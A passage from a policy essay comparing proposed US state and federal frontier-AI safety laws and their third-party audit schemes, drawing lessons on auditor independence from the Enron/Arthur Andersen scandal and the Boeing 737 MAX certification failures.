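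California's law is deliberately light. *Trust but Verify* defends it as a way to gather evidence before deciding on stricter rules, but concedes that the state will need stronger means of evaluation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. These are reasonable arguments for starting with disclosure, but a disclosure law doesn't give the state a way to check whether the disclosures are true.

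Illinois goes further by requiring an audit by someone with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law, which largely means following its own published safety framework. A company can pass easily if it commits to little in its framework, as most companies do by Stelling and colleagues' scoring. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but AI evaluators have no equivalent of the standards accountants use.

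The penalties also differ. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Under the July version of the FRONTIER bill, a single violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million.

### The three bills before Congress

All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER bill would have barred states from adding their own rules on audits and transparency.

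That version would have had licensed verifiers judge whether a developer had reached an acceptable level of safety, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers might have to decide, for example, how many cured diseases outweigh a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, so the test fails the accountants' requirement that criteria give reasonably consistent results.

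A verifier who thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then have issued a provisional order for up to 45 days and a final one for 90, renewable on new evidence. But a verifier might well find safeguards inadequate without being able to show that disaster is imminent. METR's reviewers took roughly that view of Anthropic's August risk report. The Secretary could not have issued an emergency order on such a finding.

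Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would have reported every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required licensed verifiers to audit developers twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. LawAI notes that it set aside $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have run the scheme. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry objected to its audits.

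The MONITOR bill would be stricter in one respect, because the developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model. Doubts about a model would therefore delay its release. Licensing has had some support in the industry, and OpenAI openly advocated it in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But a check before release would miss models that a company uses only internally, like Anthropic's Model 2.

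The SAFE AI draft also covers internal use. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and let CAISI require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, promise civil penalties and emergency powers in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but object that most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The government would need some of that time to hire and train evaluators, though it could begin with the two or three largest developers.

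Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

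The rule on payment sounds stronger than it is. An evaluator whose fee is safe this year can still lose next year's contract.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accountancy firms, audited the American energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in December 2001. Andersen's fees didn't depend on a favourable opinion, but in 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen's staff worked permanently in Enron's offices, so they had the kind of access that AI evaluators are now asking for. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's experts, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in 2001 Andersen removed him from Enron matters. Later that year Enron admitted that it had overstated four years of profits by nearly $600 million.

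The $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the partners in Houston. Auditors can apparently be very lenient with a client that provides only a small share of their firm's income, if they themselves depend on its fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would depend far more on each client than Andersen ever did.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, put an independent committee of each company's board in charge of hiring its auditor, and created a public body to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their auditors. The White House Accord has a similar board committee, but no ban on consulting and no inspector.

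The comparison with Andersen is limited because failures are harder to identify in AI audits. Accountants had detailed rules, and investigators could use the books to work out what the profits should have been. An AI auditor with perfect incentives might still miss a danger because nobody has settled how to measure it. Andersen had a reputation to protect with thousands of clients, and it lost nearly all of them within months of the scandal. If an AI system causes harm years after an audit, it may be impossible to show that a better auditor would have caught the problem, so a bad auditor might keep its clients.

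### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, because it could never employ enough engineers to do it all. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

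During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees originally to 2.5 degrees in the final version. Key FAA officials didn't know about the change or didn't understand its effects, so part of what they had accepted described an outdated version of the software. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report of a House of Representatives committee's investigation, cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did the FAA's work said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

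The clearest lesson for AI is that whoever delegates a check must hear about every significant change and know enough to see why it matters. A regulator that licensed private verifiers could end up in the FAA's position if a developer expanded a model's permissions after the verifier had approved it. Checkers also need protection from the managers whose schedule they might delay. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS and made it unlawful to interfere with employees who act for the FAA.

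Boeing is a poor model for outside auditing because it employed the people with delegated powers. They were closer to Anthropic's internal reviewers than to METR. MCAS was also conventional software, so engineers could trace what it had done, and they corrected it by making it compare two sensors and limiting how often it could act. The FAA was able to ground every 737 MAX in the country, and did so for 20 months. A regulator could order a developer to switch off a model on the developer's own computers, but this wouldn't disable copies that people had already downloaded.
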